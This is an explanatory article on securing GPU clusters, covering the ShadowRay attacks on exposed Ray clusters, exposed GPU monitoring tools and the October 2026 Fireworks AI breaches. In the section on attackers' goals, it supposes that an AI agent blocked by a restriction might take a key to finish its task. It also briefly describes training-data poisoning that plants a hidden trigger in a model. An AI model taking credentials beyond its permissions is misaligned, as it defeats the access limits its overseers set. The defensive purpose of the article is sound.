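# Security of GPU clusters and AI training environments

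## What a GPU cluster contains and why attackers want it

A GPU cluster is a large group of servers that hold AI chips, connected by fast networks so that all the chips can work on one job. Chipmakers first designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, but the chips also suit neural networks because they can do thousands of small multiplications at once. AI companies use GPU clusters to train their models and then to run the finished models for customers.

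Securing a cluster means keeping outsiders, and some insiders, from using it, copying what is on it or breaking it. Much of the work is the same as in any data center, such as managing passwords, updating software and isolating customers from one another. The unusual part is the value concentrated in one place. A single room can hold tens of millions of dollars of hardware, which rents for about a quarter of a million dollars a day, and a trained model that took months of computing on that hardware to produce.

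### From the server up

GPU clusters are usually built from servers that each contain eight GPUs, plus ordinary processors, memory and local disks. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) is a construction guide for neoclouds, the companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Its standard case is a cluster of 1,024 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that is still in wide use. Such a cluster has 128 servers, which cost $256,000 to $270,000 each in October 2024, or $33 million to $35 million for the servers alone.

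Each server connects to three separate networks. The backend network carries only traffic between GPUs, at 3,200 gigabits per second per server. The frontend network is normal Ethernet and connects servers to the internet, storage and the software that assigns jobs. Patel and Nishball think 200 gigabits per second is plenty for it. The management network is slower still. Operators use it to reinstall operating systems and monitor fan speeds, temperatures and power draw. It connects to each server through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can control the server even when the server is switched off.

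The management network is the cheapest of the three networks but gives the most control, because anyone who reaches the BMCs through it can replace the operating system that everything else runs on. Patel and Nishball advise neoclouds to buy generic switches for this network instead of Nvidia-branded ones. That saves money, and generic switches are no less secure, but operators still have to keep the network separate from the other two.

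Several kinds of software run on top of the hardware and make 128 machines usable as one. The scheduler queues jobs and assigns servers to them. The two common schedulers are Slurm, which came out of research supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which came out of Google's web services. Jobs usually run in containers, which are packaged programs that share the kernel, the core of their server's operating system, with other containers. A flaw in the kernel can let one container reach its neighbors. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, is a stronger boundary. Many GPU customers want neither and rent bare metal, which is the whole physical server, usually with full administrator rights. Monitoring software collects logs, error counts and the progress of each job.

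### One training job, step by step

Suppose a lab trains a language model on all 1,024 GPUs for three months.

An engineer logs in with a key and submits a script to the scheduler. The script points to the training code, which records how the lab builds its models, including the architecture, the mix of data, and settings found through many failed experiments. The job also needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a system) for the storage, the library of container images, and often an outside service that charts the run. These credentials tend to end up in the settings of every container in the job, where any program inside the container can read them.

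The scheduler picks the servers, and each one downloads the container image. Most of the image's contents come from public sources, and a malicious package among them gets the same access as the lab's own code. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022 in which an attacker uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the main public index of Python software. The package had the same name as a real component of PyTorch, the most popular AI framework. The installer gave the public index priority, so people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch got the attacker's package. It sent the attacker usernames, environment variables (which often contain credentials) and files from the user's home directory.

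Once training starts, the servers read data from storage over the frontend network. Each group of GPUs works on its own batch of text, calculates how the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) should change, and exchanges the result with the other groups over the backend network. Every group then applies the same averaged change, and the cycle repeats. The weights therefore sit in GPU memory all over the cluster for the whole three months. If the model fits into one server, each of the 128 servers has a full copy, and an intruder with administrator rights on any of them can try to read it. Operators usually leave the backend traffic unencrypted for speed.

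Every hour or so, the training job writes a checkpoint to storage, a saved copy from which the run can restart after a fault. A checkpoint holds the model's current weights and the running averages that the training program needs to resume, so it is larger than the weights alone. A thief who copies one gets the model as trained so far, without waiting for the run to finish. Attackers can also use checkpoints to run their own code, because a common checkpoint format, Python's pickle, allows a file to run code on the machine that opens it. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that new ones were still appearing a year later.

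When training ends, the lab copies the finished weights from training storage to the servers that will handle customer requests, and usually to a backup as well. Different credentials protect these copies, so an attacker can steal the model by compromising whichever set is weakest.

### Who runs which part

A lab may own its cluster, rent whole servers, or share servers with other tenants (customers whose work runs on the same infrastructure). This arrangement determines who has to protect each layer.

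| Layer | Lab owns the cluster | Lab rents bare metal | Lab shares servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, guards | Lab or its landlord | Provider | Provider |
| Management network and BMCs | Lab | Provider | Provider |
| Networks between servers | Lab | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system on the server | Lab | Lab | Provider |
| Scheduler | Lab | Lab or provider | Usually provider |
| Container contents, code, data, credentials | Lab | Lab | Lab |

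The bottom row stays the same no matter who owns the building. A lab that leaves a storage key in a public code repository exposes its data in every case.

Security gaps arise in the middle rows. A bare-metal customer has administrator rights, which often give access to the BMC and the firmware on the server's components. Reinstalling the operating system does not clean either of these, so the provider has to clean them separately before the next customer arrives. The provider also has to stop one customer's servers from communicating with another's. Measures that stop one tenant from seeing or changing another's work are called tenant isolation. Because customers control the servers, the provider has to enforce isolation outside the server's operating system, either in the switches or in a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system.

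Patel and Nishball tell new neoclouds to leave out the DPUs. Together with a cheaper processor and half the memory, this saves $13,600 a server, or $1.74 million on the 1,024-GPU cluster. They argue that customers often get bare metal anyway, which removes the need for virtual networks. That holds if one customer has the whole cluster. If several customers share it, only the switches separate them, and somebody has to configure the switches correctly each time a customer comes or goes. The couple of dozen "emerging" neoclouds that Patel and Nishball count are under the most pressure to save this money and have the least practice at working without DPUs. Patel and Nishball describe them as relatively inexperienced at running data centers.

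Brokers and marketplaces rent out GPUs that other companies own, so a customer may not know whose building the job runs in. The operator may also be a competitor, as SpaceX is for other AI companies because it makes the chatbot Grok. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX computing capacity through 2029, and that Google has a deal worth about $920 million a month. Contracts address most of this concern, and confidential computing hardware encrypts data while the chip processes it so that the operator cannot read it. Renters may set security conditions too. When Elon Musk asked in December 2026 to rent other companies' GPUs for Grok, one of the conditions, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, was "good software and physical security".

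### What any data center has, and what is particular to AI

BMCs, management networks, schedulers, containers, stolen passwords and careless tenants all predate the AI boom, and so do the protections. University supercomputers used Slurm to run single jobs across thousands of machines long before language models. But their users were mostly colleagues, and much of the software is still designed as if anyone who can submit a job can be trusted.

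GPU clusters differ from ordinary server fleets in ways that affect security. On the backend network, servers write directly into each other's memory without going through the operating system, so this traffic bypasses the firewall on each server. The people training the model will notice if security software slows the GPUs by a few percent. One stalled server stops the rest, because every GPU waits for the others before taking the next step, whereas a web company can lose one server in 128 with little effect.

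Model weights are also small for something so expensive to make. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Copying the weights takes 80 seconds at 200 gigabits per second, the frontend speed of a single server, and about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit line.

### What there is to take, and who wants it

Computing time is the easiest asset to turn into money. A thief with no interest in AI can mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs, run models on them for paying customers or resell the access. Most of these thieves are ordinary criminals. The market makes turning computing time into money easier every year. On December 1, 2026, for example, S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has priced power and natural gas since the 1990s, began publishing daily prices for GPU rental.

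The law also shuts out some buyers. A US rule of November 2026 closed off the overseas data centers where Chinese firms had been renting Nvidia chips. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, an eight-GPU server with Nvidia's B300 chip now costs about $3 million in China, against $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. One Shenzhen reseller could not find any to rent either. Anyone facing those prices has a motive to rent under a false name or from someone who stole the access, though the prices are no evidence of how often this happens.

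Rival companies and states want model weights. A company that has them can avoid the cost of training. A state can study them or run the model without safeguards, since anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. RAND, a US research institute, sorts attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the most capable states, and bases its security levels on which category a system is likely to withstand.

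Design knowledge goes to the same buyers, often through an insider, because much of it is in documents and in people's heads. It covers how to wire the chips, how to keep a thousand of them working through constant small failures, and which data to use. It stays useful longer than stolen weights because it can also be used to build the next model. Training data has a wider market. Rivals want the expensive parts, such as examples written by paid experts, and criminals want private data for extortion.

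Every kind of attacker wants credentials because they give access to the other targets. A key in a training container may open the storage, the code repository and the company's cloud account. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task with little supervision, count as attackers mainly because they may take credentials. An agent that hits a restriction may take a key to finish its task faster, without planning to sell it and without any malice that a background check could have found.

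Attackers may also want to stop a training run or corrupt it. Extortionists, resentful employees and states in a conflict all have reasons to halt a cluster. An attacker who can write to the storage can also add poisoned examples to the training data, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Smith and Ingram give the example of an image model that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign if there is a yellow square on it. They argue that attackers on AI systems are moving from older aims, such as gaining administrator rights and spreading through a network, to manipulating the model's behavior. That may well be right for AI systems in daily operation, but on a training cluster the older aims come first, because attackers can't alter the data without access to the storage. Smith and Ingram also cite work which finds that breaking into the system is often more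 practical than the mathematical attacks common in academic journals.

### What a day on the cluster is worth

The 1,024-GPU cluster provides 1,024 × 24 = 24,576 GPU-hours a day. The hourly rates below, for four Nvidia chips from oldest to newest, come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), dated November 28. The other figures are calculated by multiplication.

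| Chip | Per GPU-hour | Cluster per day | Cluster per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $72,000 | $507,000 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $169,000 | $1.18 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $234,000 | $1.64 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $267,000 | $1.87 million |

These figures are rough because trackers disagree, especially on the B300. Freedom Bunker quotes one at $7.19 an hour in the same period, which would lower the daily cost to $177,000. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. The B200 figure looks solid. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists the chip at $8.87 an hour for clusters of 256 or more, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a closely related chip at $10.58. A quarter of a million dollars a day is therefore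 about right for a cluster of recent chips, and a week's outage wastes a little over $1.6 million in rent. Amazon charges for Capacity Blocks up front. A lab that owns its cluster loses the same sum in forgone use, and in either case the model comes out a week late, which may cost more than the rent.

The damage from an attack depends heavily on whether usable checkpoints remain. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash loses half an hour of work on average, which is 512 GPU-hours, or about $4,900 at the B200 price. If an intruder crashes the run on day 60 and also deletes the checkpoints, the lab loses 60 days of work, or $14 million. A long-established protection is to keep a second copy that the cluster's own credentials cannot delete. This helps less against corrupted data, because copies made after the corruption are corrupted too, and someone has to work out which was the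 last clean one.

Stolen weights are harder to price, and nobody publishes a going rate. One measure is the cost of training the model again. Ninety days on the B200 cluster costs $21 million before salaries and failed experiments, as much as a 13-week outage. Leading labs spend far more. Sen puts Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, though some of that may not be for training.

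Retraining cost probably overstates what a thief could earn, and it is a poor measure of what the owner loses. The owner still has the model after the theft and loses only exclusive use of it, which is worth less as competitors catch up. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that the price of AI output plunged over the year because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while GPU rents rose. Someone selling answers from a stolen model would therefore earn less for them and pay more for the chips to produce them. A state that wants the model for its own hackers does not have to sell anything, and neither price matters much to it.

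## ShadowRay: computing time stolen through exposed cluster software

The most direct way to steal computing time is to submit jobs to cluster software that has no login. Criminals have done this since at least September 2023 on clusters that run Ray, a popular program for spreading AI work across many machines. Oligo Security, an application security firm, uncovered the thefts in March 2024, named them ShadowRay, and described them as the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads in the wild.

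### Why Ray took work from strangers

Ray is free software for running a Python program on many machines at once. An engineer marks the parts of the program that can run in parallel. Ray tracks which machines have free processors, sends them the parts and collects the results. AI teams use it to train models and run finished ones, often on top of Kubernetes. Its developer, Anyscale, says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it.

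One machine in each Ray cluster serves a web dashboard on network port 8265. The same port accepts jobs, which are ordinary web requests containing a command for Ray to run on the cluster. Until late 2025, Ray had no way to check who had sent a request, so anyone who could reach the port could run any command, including one that listed the machine's passwords or downloaded more software.

Ray's developers deliberately left out the login because they expected operators to run Ray on a closed network where every user was trusted, much as university supercomputer centers did. But many clusters were open to the internet, often because Ray was set to listen on the address 0.0.0.0. This setting accepts connections from every network the machine is attached to, rather than only from the machine itself. Oligo Security found that many ready-made templates for installing Ray used 0.0.0.0, and that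 Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged it. On a cloud server without a firewall, that setting exposes the job interface to the public internet.

### The first campaign

In late 2023 the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them. The fifth, the missing login, is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalog of known software flaws, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale said it was not a flaw, so the catalog marks it "disputed", which does not mean that either side is right.

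Many scanning tools ignore entries labeled as disputed, and Google's database of flaws in open-source software did not list this one at the time. A security team could therefore scan its Ray cluster and get a clean result even though the job interface was open.

The earliest break-in that Oligo could date was on September 5, 2023, before the catalog entry existed. By March 2024 the firm had found hundreds of compromised clusters among thousands of exposed servers. Most of the compromised clusters already had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. A reverse shell is a connection that the victim's machine opens to the attacker, who can then run commands on that machine. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 participants in a mining pool, a group of miners who combine their work and split the proceeds.

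The clusters also held credentials for cloud accounts, production databases, OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe, some of them in the settings of running jobs. The job history showed that attackers had copied password files. With a stolen Hugging Face token, they could have replaced a company's published models with altered ones.

Oligo estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It priced the most expensive type at $858,480 a year on Amazon's cloud, and at that rate a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Some of the machines held cheaper workstation cards, so the estimate is probably too high. It also reflects what the computing time would have cost to rent, which is far more than the thieves made from it.

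### The second wave

The thefts continued after the report. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, published in November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo described a new group that had been using the same interface, possibly since September 2024. They estimated that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report.

That number includes decoys set up by researchers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. A caption in their report gives the growth as tenfold, which does not fit a rise from a few thousand. Still, it is clear enough that the number grew, even though the problem had been public for two years.

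The attack ran in stages, and most of them used Ray exactly as its developers intended:

1. The attackers sent a small job to many Ray addresses. The job told the server to contact an address they controlled, so vulnerable machines reported themselves.
2. A second job counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and claimed 60% of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue.
3. Ray's own scheduling function then ran the malicious program on every machine in the cluster.
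4. The program installed a miner under a harmless-looking name such as "dns-filter", added the attackers' login key and set a timer that downloaded a fresh copy every 15 minutes.
5. Compromised clusters searched for other exposed clusters and attacked those.

The attackers also killed rival gangs' miners and blocked their mining pools. They hid their own GPU use. On one cluster, a miner appeared to hold 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% utilization. Comments in the attackers' code suggest that a language model wrote much of it. GitLab, the code-hosting site where the group kept its programs, removed the group's account on November 5. The group had moved to GitHub by November 10, lost that account on November 17 and opened another within two hours.

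The losses went beyond mining. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets that the attackers could access. They also found a database password with full administrator rights and a tool for flooding websites with traffic.

### Flaw or misuse?

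In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send. Anyone who can reach the dashboard can therefore already run code, and the missing login gives an attacker nothing more. In Anyscale's view, operators have to build the protection around the cluster themselves. The company also worried that users would rely too much on a login and stop isolating their clusters. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release.

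The critics accept that Ray is safe on a closed network, but they object that many people do not run it on one and that the developers could see this. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had never heard of the job interface or the CVE. A warning in the documentation did little for them, especially when an official installation guide contradicted it. In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), Anyscale called the attacked clusters "misconfigured", noted that its own paid service had always had a login, and released a tool to check for open ports.

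A separate flaw later weakened the assumption that Ray is safe inside a network boundary. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explained how a malicious web page could reach Ray on a developer's own laptop. The page tricks the browser into treating the attacker's site and the local Ray dashboard as the same site, then sends the dashboard a command. The attack needs no port open to the internet because the developer's browser is already inside the boundary. On August 17, 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix it. A fix had been available since November 2025. Requiring a login token would also have stopped the attack, since the page cannot read or guess it.

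Anyscale was right that a login does not replace a closed network. But the critics have the stronger case on the main question, because more servers were exposed after two years of advice than before it. Anyscale has since slowly moved most of the way to the critics' position.

The login arrived in Ray 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, eight days after Oligo's second report. It uses a token, a long secret string that every machine and user of the cluster must present. Anyscale promised in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) that the login would become the default, but 2.52.0 shipped with it switched off. The same day, the security firm VulnCheck filed a new CVE for that default, rated 9.3. The entry was withdrawn from the CVE catalog on December 2. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the US government's record of the entry, the reasons were the vendor's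 security model and a conflict with the older CVE.

According to Ray's current documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for clusters that a script starts on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends it to all clusters. The original vulnerability entry is still open, and it was still marked as disputed in October 2026 in OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), part of the Google database that once lacked it.

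### What a stolen GPU earns

Mining on a hijacked GPU brings in far less than the owner loses in rent. Lumelsky and Elbaz base their description of GPU mining as a goldmine on the rental price of an A100, an older Nvidia data center chip, which is $3 to $4 an hour. The income from mining itself can be roughly estimated from the price of electricity.

Anyone can mine cryptocurrency, so miners keep joining until the income barely covers the power bill of those with cheap electricity. An A100 draws about 400 watts at full load, which uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day. At 5 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $0.48 to $0.96, so a day's mining should earn roughly 50 cents to a dollar.

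| One A100 for one day | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rental price, at $3 to $4 an hour | $72 to $96 |
| Estimated mining income | $0.50 to $1 |
| Result for someone who rents the GPU to mine | Loss of $71 or more |
| Result for a thief | Gain of $0.50 to $1 |

Coin prices can move faster than miners enter or leave, so the true figure may be several times higher or lower in a given month. Even at ten times the estimate, mining would earn less than the chip costs to rent, so no paying customer would use it this way.

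The thief pays for neither the chips nor the power, so all of the income is profit. A thousand stolen A100s would bring in perhaps $500 to $1,000 a day while depriving their owners of at least $72,000 worth of computing. Each new victim takes almost no extra work, because the attack spreads by itself. The attackers also make some money from CPUs, since XMRig, the program they used most, mainly mines Monero, a currency designed to favor CPUs over GPUs.

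Reselling the stolen computing time should pay better than mining. At a tenth of the market price, an A100 would bring in $7 to $10 a day. But a reseller needs customers and someone to serve them, while a miner needs only a connection to a mining pool. Techzine reported on a group that searched for exposed AI servers, tested them and sold access. Researchers' decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions on such servers between December 2025 and January 2026. *Proof Over Prediction*, from the security firm Zenity, describes attackers who ran their own AI agents on hijacked servers instead of selling access.

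### Monitoring tools on the open internet

A miner that hides from Ray's dashboard should still show up in a tool that reads the GPU directly, such as Nvidia's DCGM Exporter. This tool publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use, power draw and errors for other programs to collect. In 2026 the security firm Lava found that many operators had exposed these readings to the internet.

In four scans between March and May, Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing the GPU monitoring tool without requiring a login, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The servers exposed data on over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million, at nearly 300 organizations, including each chip's exact model and how busy it was. Nearly 60% of the GPUs were idle when Lava looked, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed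 GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. A thief could use this data to choose machines where nobody would notice a miner for a while.

About a quarter of the exposed servers also served debugging pages meant for programmers. An outsider could crash the tool by holding open enough requests to these pages to exhaust its memory. The operator could then no longer monitor the GPUs, and the strain could slow jobs on the same server. Lava's researchers got the same pages when they ran Nvidia's official container unmodified. Lava had first assumed that operators switched the pages on by mistake. Nvidia accepted the report, rated the flaw (CVE-2026-47483) 8.2 out of 10 and published a bulletin on July 28, 2026.

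This is much milder than ShadowRay, because a stranger cannot run code through DCGM Exporter, but it involves the same assumption that someone else has closed the network. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, openly relied on that assumption when its own monitoring tool turned out to accept connections from any network. AMD acknowledged that a remote attacker could change GPU settings without a login, but argued that data centers' firewalls greatly reduce the risk. That is true where firewalls exist, but Lava found 2,000 servers without them.

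Customers had set up many of the exposed tools themselves. The largest group was at Voltage Park, a neocloud, which confirmed that customers had installed all 71 DCGM Exporters exposed there. Its security team then contacted those customers. Voltage Park was not at fault for those installations, but a provider can scan its own addresses from outside more easily than each customer can.

### How often attackers try

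The cloud security company Wiz, which tracks attacks across thousands of companies' cloud environments, reported in its *Cloud Threat Highlights* that activity against AI infrastructure roughly doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The volume was still relatively low, and Wiz acknowledges that some of the increase in findings comes from security firms, including itself, looking harder at AI. Wiz also saw cryptocurrency miners in model-serving systems at several cloud providers. One miner displayed a fake training message to blend in.

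Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers attacks recorded by decoy servers that imitate real AI software. Many of them targeted LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to several AI companies' models and holds the keys for each. One group used the LiteLLM page for testing connections to outside tools. It set up a fake connection that downloaded and started a cryptocurrency miner, deleted the downloaded files from disk while the miner kept running in memory, and then reported a successful test. Separately, attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM itself in 2026.

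Other attackers extracted LiteLLM's master key from the running program because it was not stored in any file. Some did not need to, since the decoy still had the default key from the installation instructions. Researchers leave decoys open on purpose, so decoys cannot show how many real companies lose anything, but they do show that strangers find open AI servers and know how to exploit them. Wiz advises companies to treat any internet-facing server without a login as already compromised.

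### Closing the port

Either a login or a closed port would have kept the ShadowRay attackers out. It is better for developers to require a login by default, because that one change protects every user who never reads the manual. Wiz lists Ollama, Langflow, Flowise and several other AI tools that still ship without one. According to the development version of Ray's documentation, from version 2.61 onward a multi-machine cluster will not start without a token unless the operator explicitly turns the login off.

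The limits of Ray's token partly justify Anyscale's earlier concern. Everyone on the cluster shares one token, it never expires, and it crosses the network in readable form unless the connection is encrypted. Operators therefore still need to keep the port off the internet. They can have Ray listen on a private address and let engineers reach the dashboard through an encrypted tunnel. Monitoring tools need to respond only to the server that collects their readings.

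Outgoing connections should also be restricted. A miner earns nothing unless it can reach its pool, which a training server has no need to contact. Allowing connections only to a short list of destinations would have cut off the attackers' income, but perhaps not the malware, which came from GitLab and GitHub, sites that many AI teams need.

None of this helps with a cluster that nobody remembers. Operators need a list of everything they run that is reachable from outside, and the reliable way to make one is to scan their own addresses from the internet, as Lava and the criminals do. Anyscale's port checker does part of this, but it has to run on a known cluster and can miss ports that a firewall has redirected. New defaults arrive only with an upgrade, so an old Ray cluster that a departed engineer left running will keep accepting work from anyone until somebody finds it.

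## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

In October 2026, attackers breached Fireworks AI, first with the company's own internal credentials and then through a cloud provider that hosted some of its machines. Its systems required logins, unlike the clusters breached in the ShadowRay attacks. Fireworks runs open AI models for companies that do not want to operate GPUs themselves. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The attackers stole data belonging to three of them, Uber, Notion and Cursor.

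### Two separate break-ins

On October 6 Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had accessed the settings of evaluation jobs, which test a model's performance, in a limited number of customer accounts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's reconstruction from the companies' notices and state filings, explains that customers had stored API keys and tokens in those settings. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify the account it is using and, usually, the account to bill.

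In its first bulletin, on October 9, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or the prompts and responses passing through running models. On November 9, after an investigation by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks expanded the list of affected data to include account and billing information and, for a small set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. "Incomplete" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training or partial copies of finished models. The difference matters to the models' owners because a late checkpoint can be usable, while half a copied file is close to useless. By mid-November Fireworks had not explained how the attackers got the internal credentials.

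The second break-in began with a security incident on October 23 at an outside cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks. The next day the intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorized workload on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks noticed the same day, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to the Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

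| | First break-in | Second break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Fireworks' internal credentials | Outside cloud provider hosting development machines |
| When Fireworks noticed | October 6 | October 24, the day it happened |
| What the intruder reached | Customers' stored keys and tokens, account and billing information, some datasets and incomplete weights | Further customer data, in tens of thousands of files by one unnamed account |

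*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin, gives more detail about the less sensitive data, which included metadata, such as the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources, along with addresses, invoices and account balances. Fireworks does not store card numbers. The summary lists everything together, so it is unclear which break-in exposed the metadata.

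Yang also gives the fullest account of what Fireworks changed. The company revoked or replaced the affected credentials, removed privileges that accounts did not need, and blocked the attackers from creating new credentials. It restricted the network paths between its systems, tightened access to storage, and improved its logging. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. Fireworks could have taken nearly all of these measures in September. It had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

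### Uber, Notion and Cursor

The attackers used the stolen credentials to read Uber's data on October 7, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and two days before it told Uber. The data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never fired. David attributes the access to valid supplier credentials, and monitoring for failed logins does not flag their use.

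Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks as soon as it learned of the breach, and by October 13 it had established that the attackers had read drivers' personal information. The first filings covered 1,873 people in Rhode Island, 3,430 in South Carolina and 2,567 in Massachusetts, according to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*. Inc. Russia later reported that Uber was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that the attackers had taken their names, addresses, birth dates and license numbers.

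Fireworks contacted Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, on November 2. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the first sample of stolen data contained only synthetic test data. Notion still disconnected from Fireworks on the morning of November 3 and deleted its data there on November 4. Fireworks warned on November 6 that the attackers might have reached customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed the final set of data, which included transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI assistant.

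Notion said fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. Most of the transcripts had no label identifying the user, but they contained whatever the user had typed, including any passwords. Infobae reported that on November 11 Notion revoked the keys to its own service that it had found in affected users' messages.

Notion's contract barred Fireworks from keeping its chat transcripts, but HeadTopics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク*, a repost of Japanese press coverage, reports that the Fireworks service Notion used had kept them. EconoTimes' *Fireworks' Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, said that the account-wide setting against keeping data is off by default, and that turning it on does not delete files customers have already uploaded for batch jobs. Notion used Fireworks to sort chats into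 categories, and if it did so in batches, the files would have stayed until someone at Notion deleted them.

The attack on Cursor, an AI coding company, went furthest, because each credential led to another. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* gives the order:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It opened a read-only storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks.
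2. The storage held traces, which are records of what a coding agent did during a session. Most dated from 2025, and some contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's online business tools, including archived code, support records and more credentials that customers had sent to the support team.
4. On October 29 the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace.

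Cursor estimated that the traces came from less than 0.05% of its users and that the exposed credentials belonged to less than 0.01% of its customers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's notice that the altered extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, during which up to 5,000 developers may have received it.

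The extension tried to install the attacker's key for SSH, the standard way to log in to another computer remotely. Programming errors made this fail on many Windows and Mac machines where SSH was not already turned on. Cursor warned customers the next day and blocked the last malicious activity on November 1.

### Which break-in did the damage?

Uber's loss was part of the first break-in, since it happened more than two weeks before the cloud provider's incident. Inc. Russia, however, dates the start of the breaches to October 23.

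Press reports disagree about how Notion's data was stolen, sometimes within the same outlet. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, traces the theft to the cloud provider. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* attributes it to the misuse of internal credentials. Notion's notice mentions neither. Fireworks contacted Notion nine days after the second break-in and almost four weeks after the first, which points to the cloud provider. This is weak evidence, because Fireworks was still finding new damage from the first break-in in November. The first UA.News article also misreports Notion's "fewer than 1% of workspaces" as approximately 1% of users.

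The theft of Cursor's key seems to fit the first break-in, in which the attackers targeted customers' stored secrets. David cautions that none of the companies' statements confirm that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

### Why stolen model access is easy to sell

Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. According to Claims Journal, the evidence for this concerned the early October break-in, and Fireworks did not say who was behind the second.

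Stolen keys are better to sell than stolen GPUs because the seller doesn't have to install anything on the victim's machines or keep a server running there. The AI company does the computing and bills the victim, who may not look at the bill for weeks. The seller loads many keys into a gateway, a program that takes requests in a standard format and forwards each one with a key that still works. Buyers pay for access to the gateway and never see a key.

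Greig cites Google's security researchers, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and totals of up to $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access. Some gangs now specialize in breaking in and hand the access to others who resell it, so the thieves don't have to find customers.

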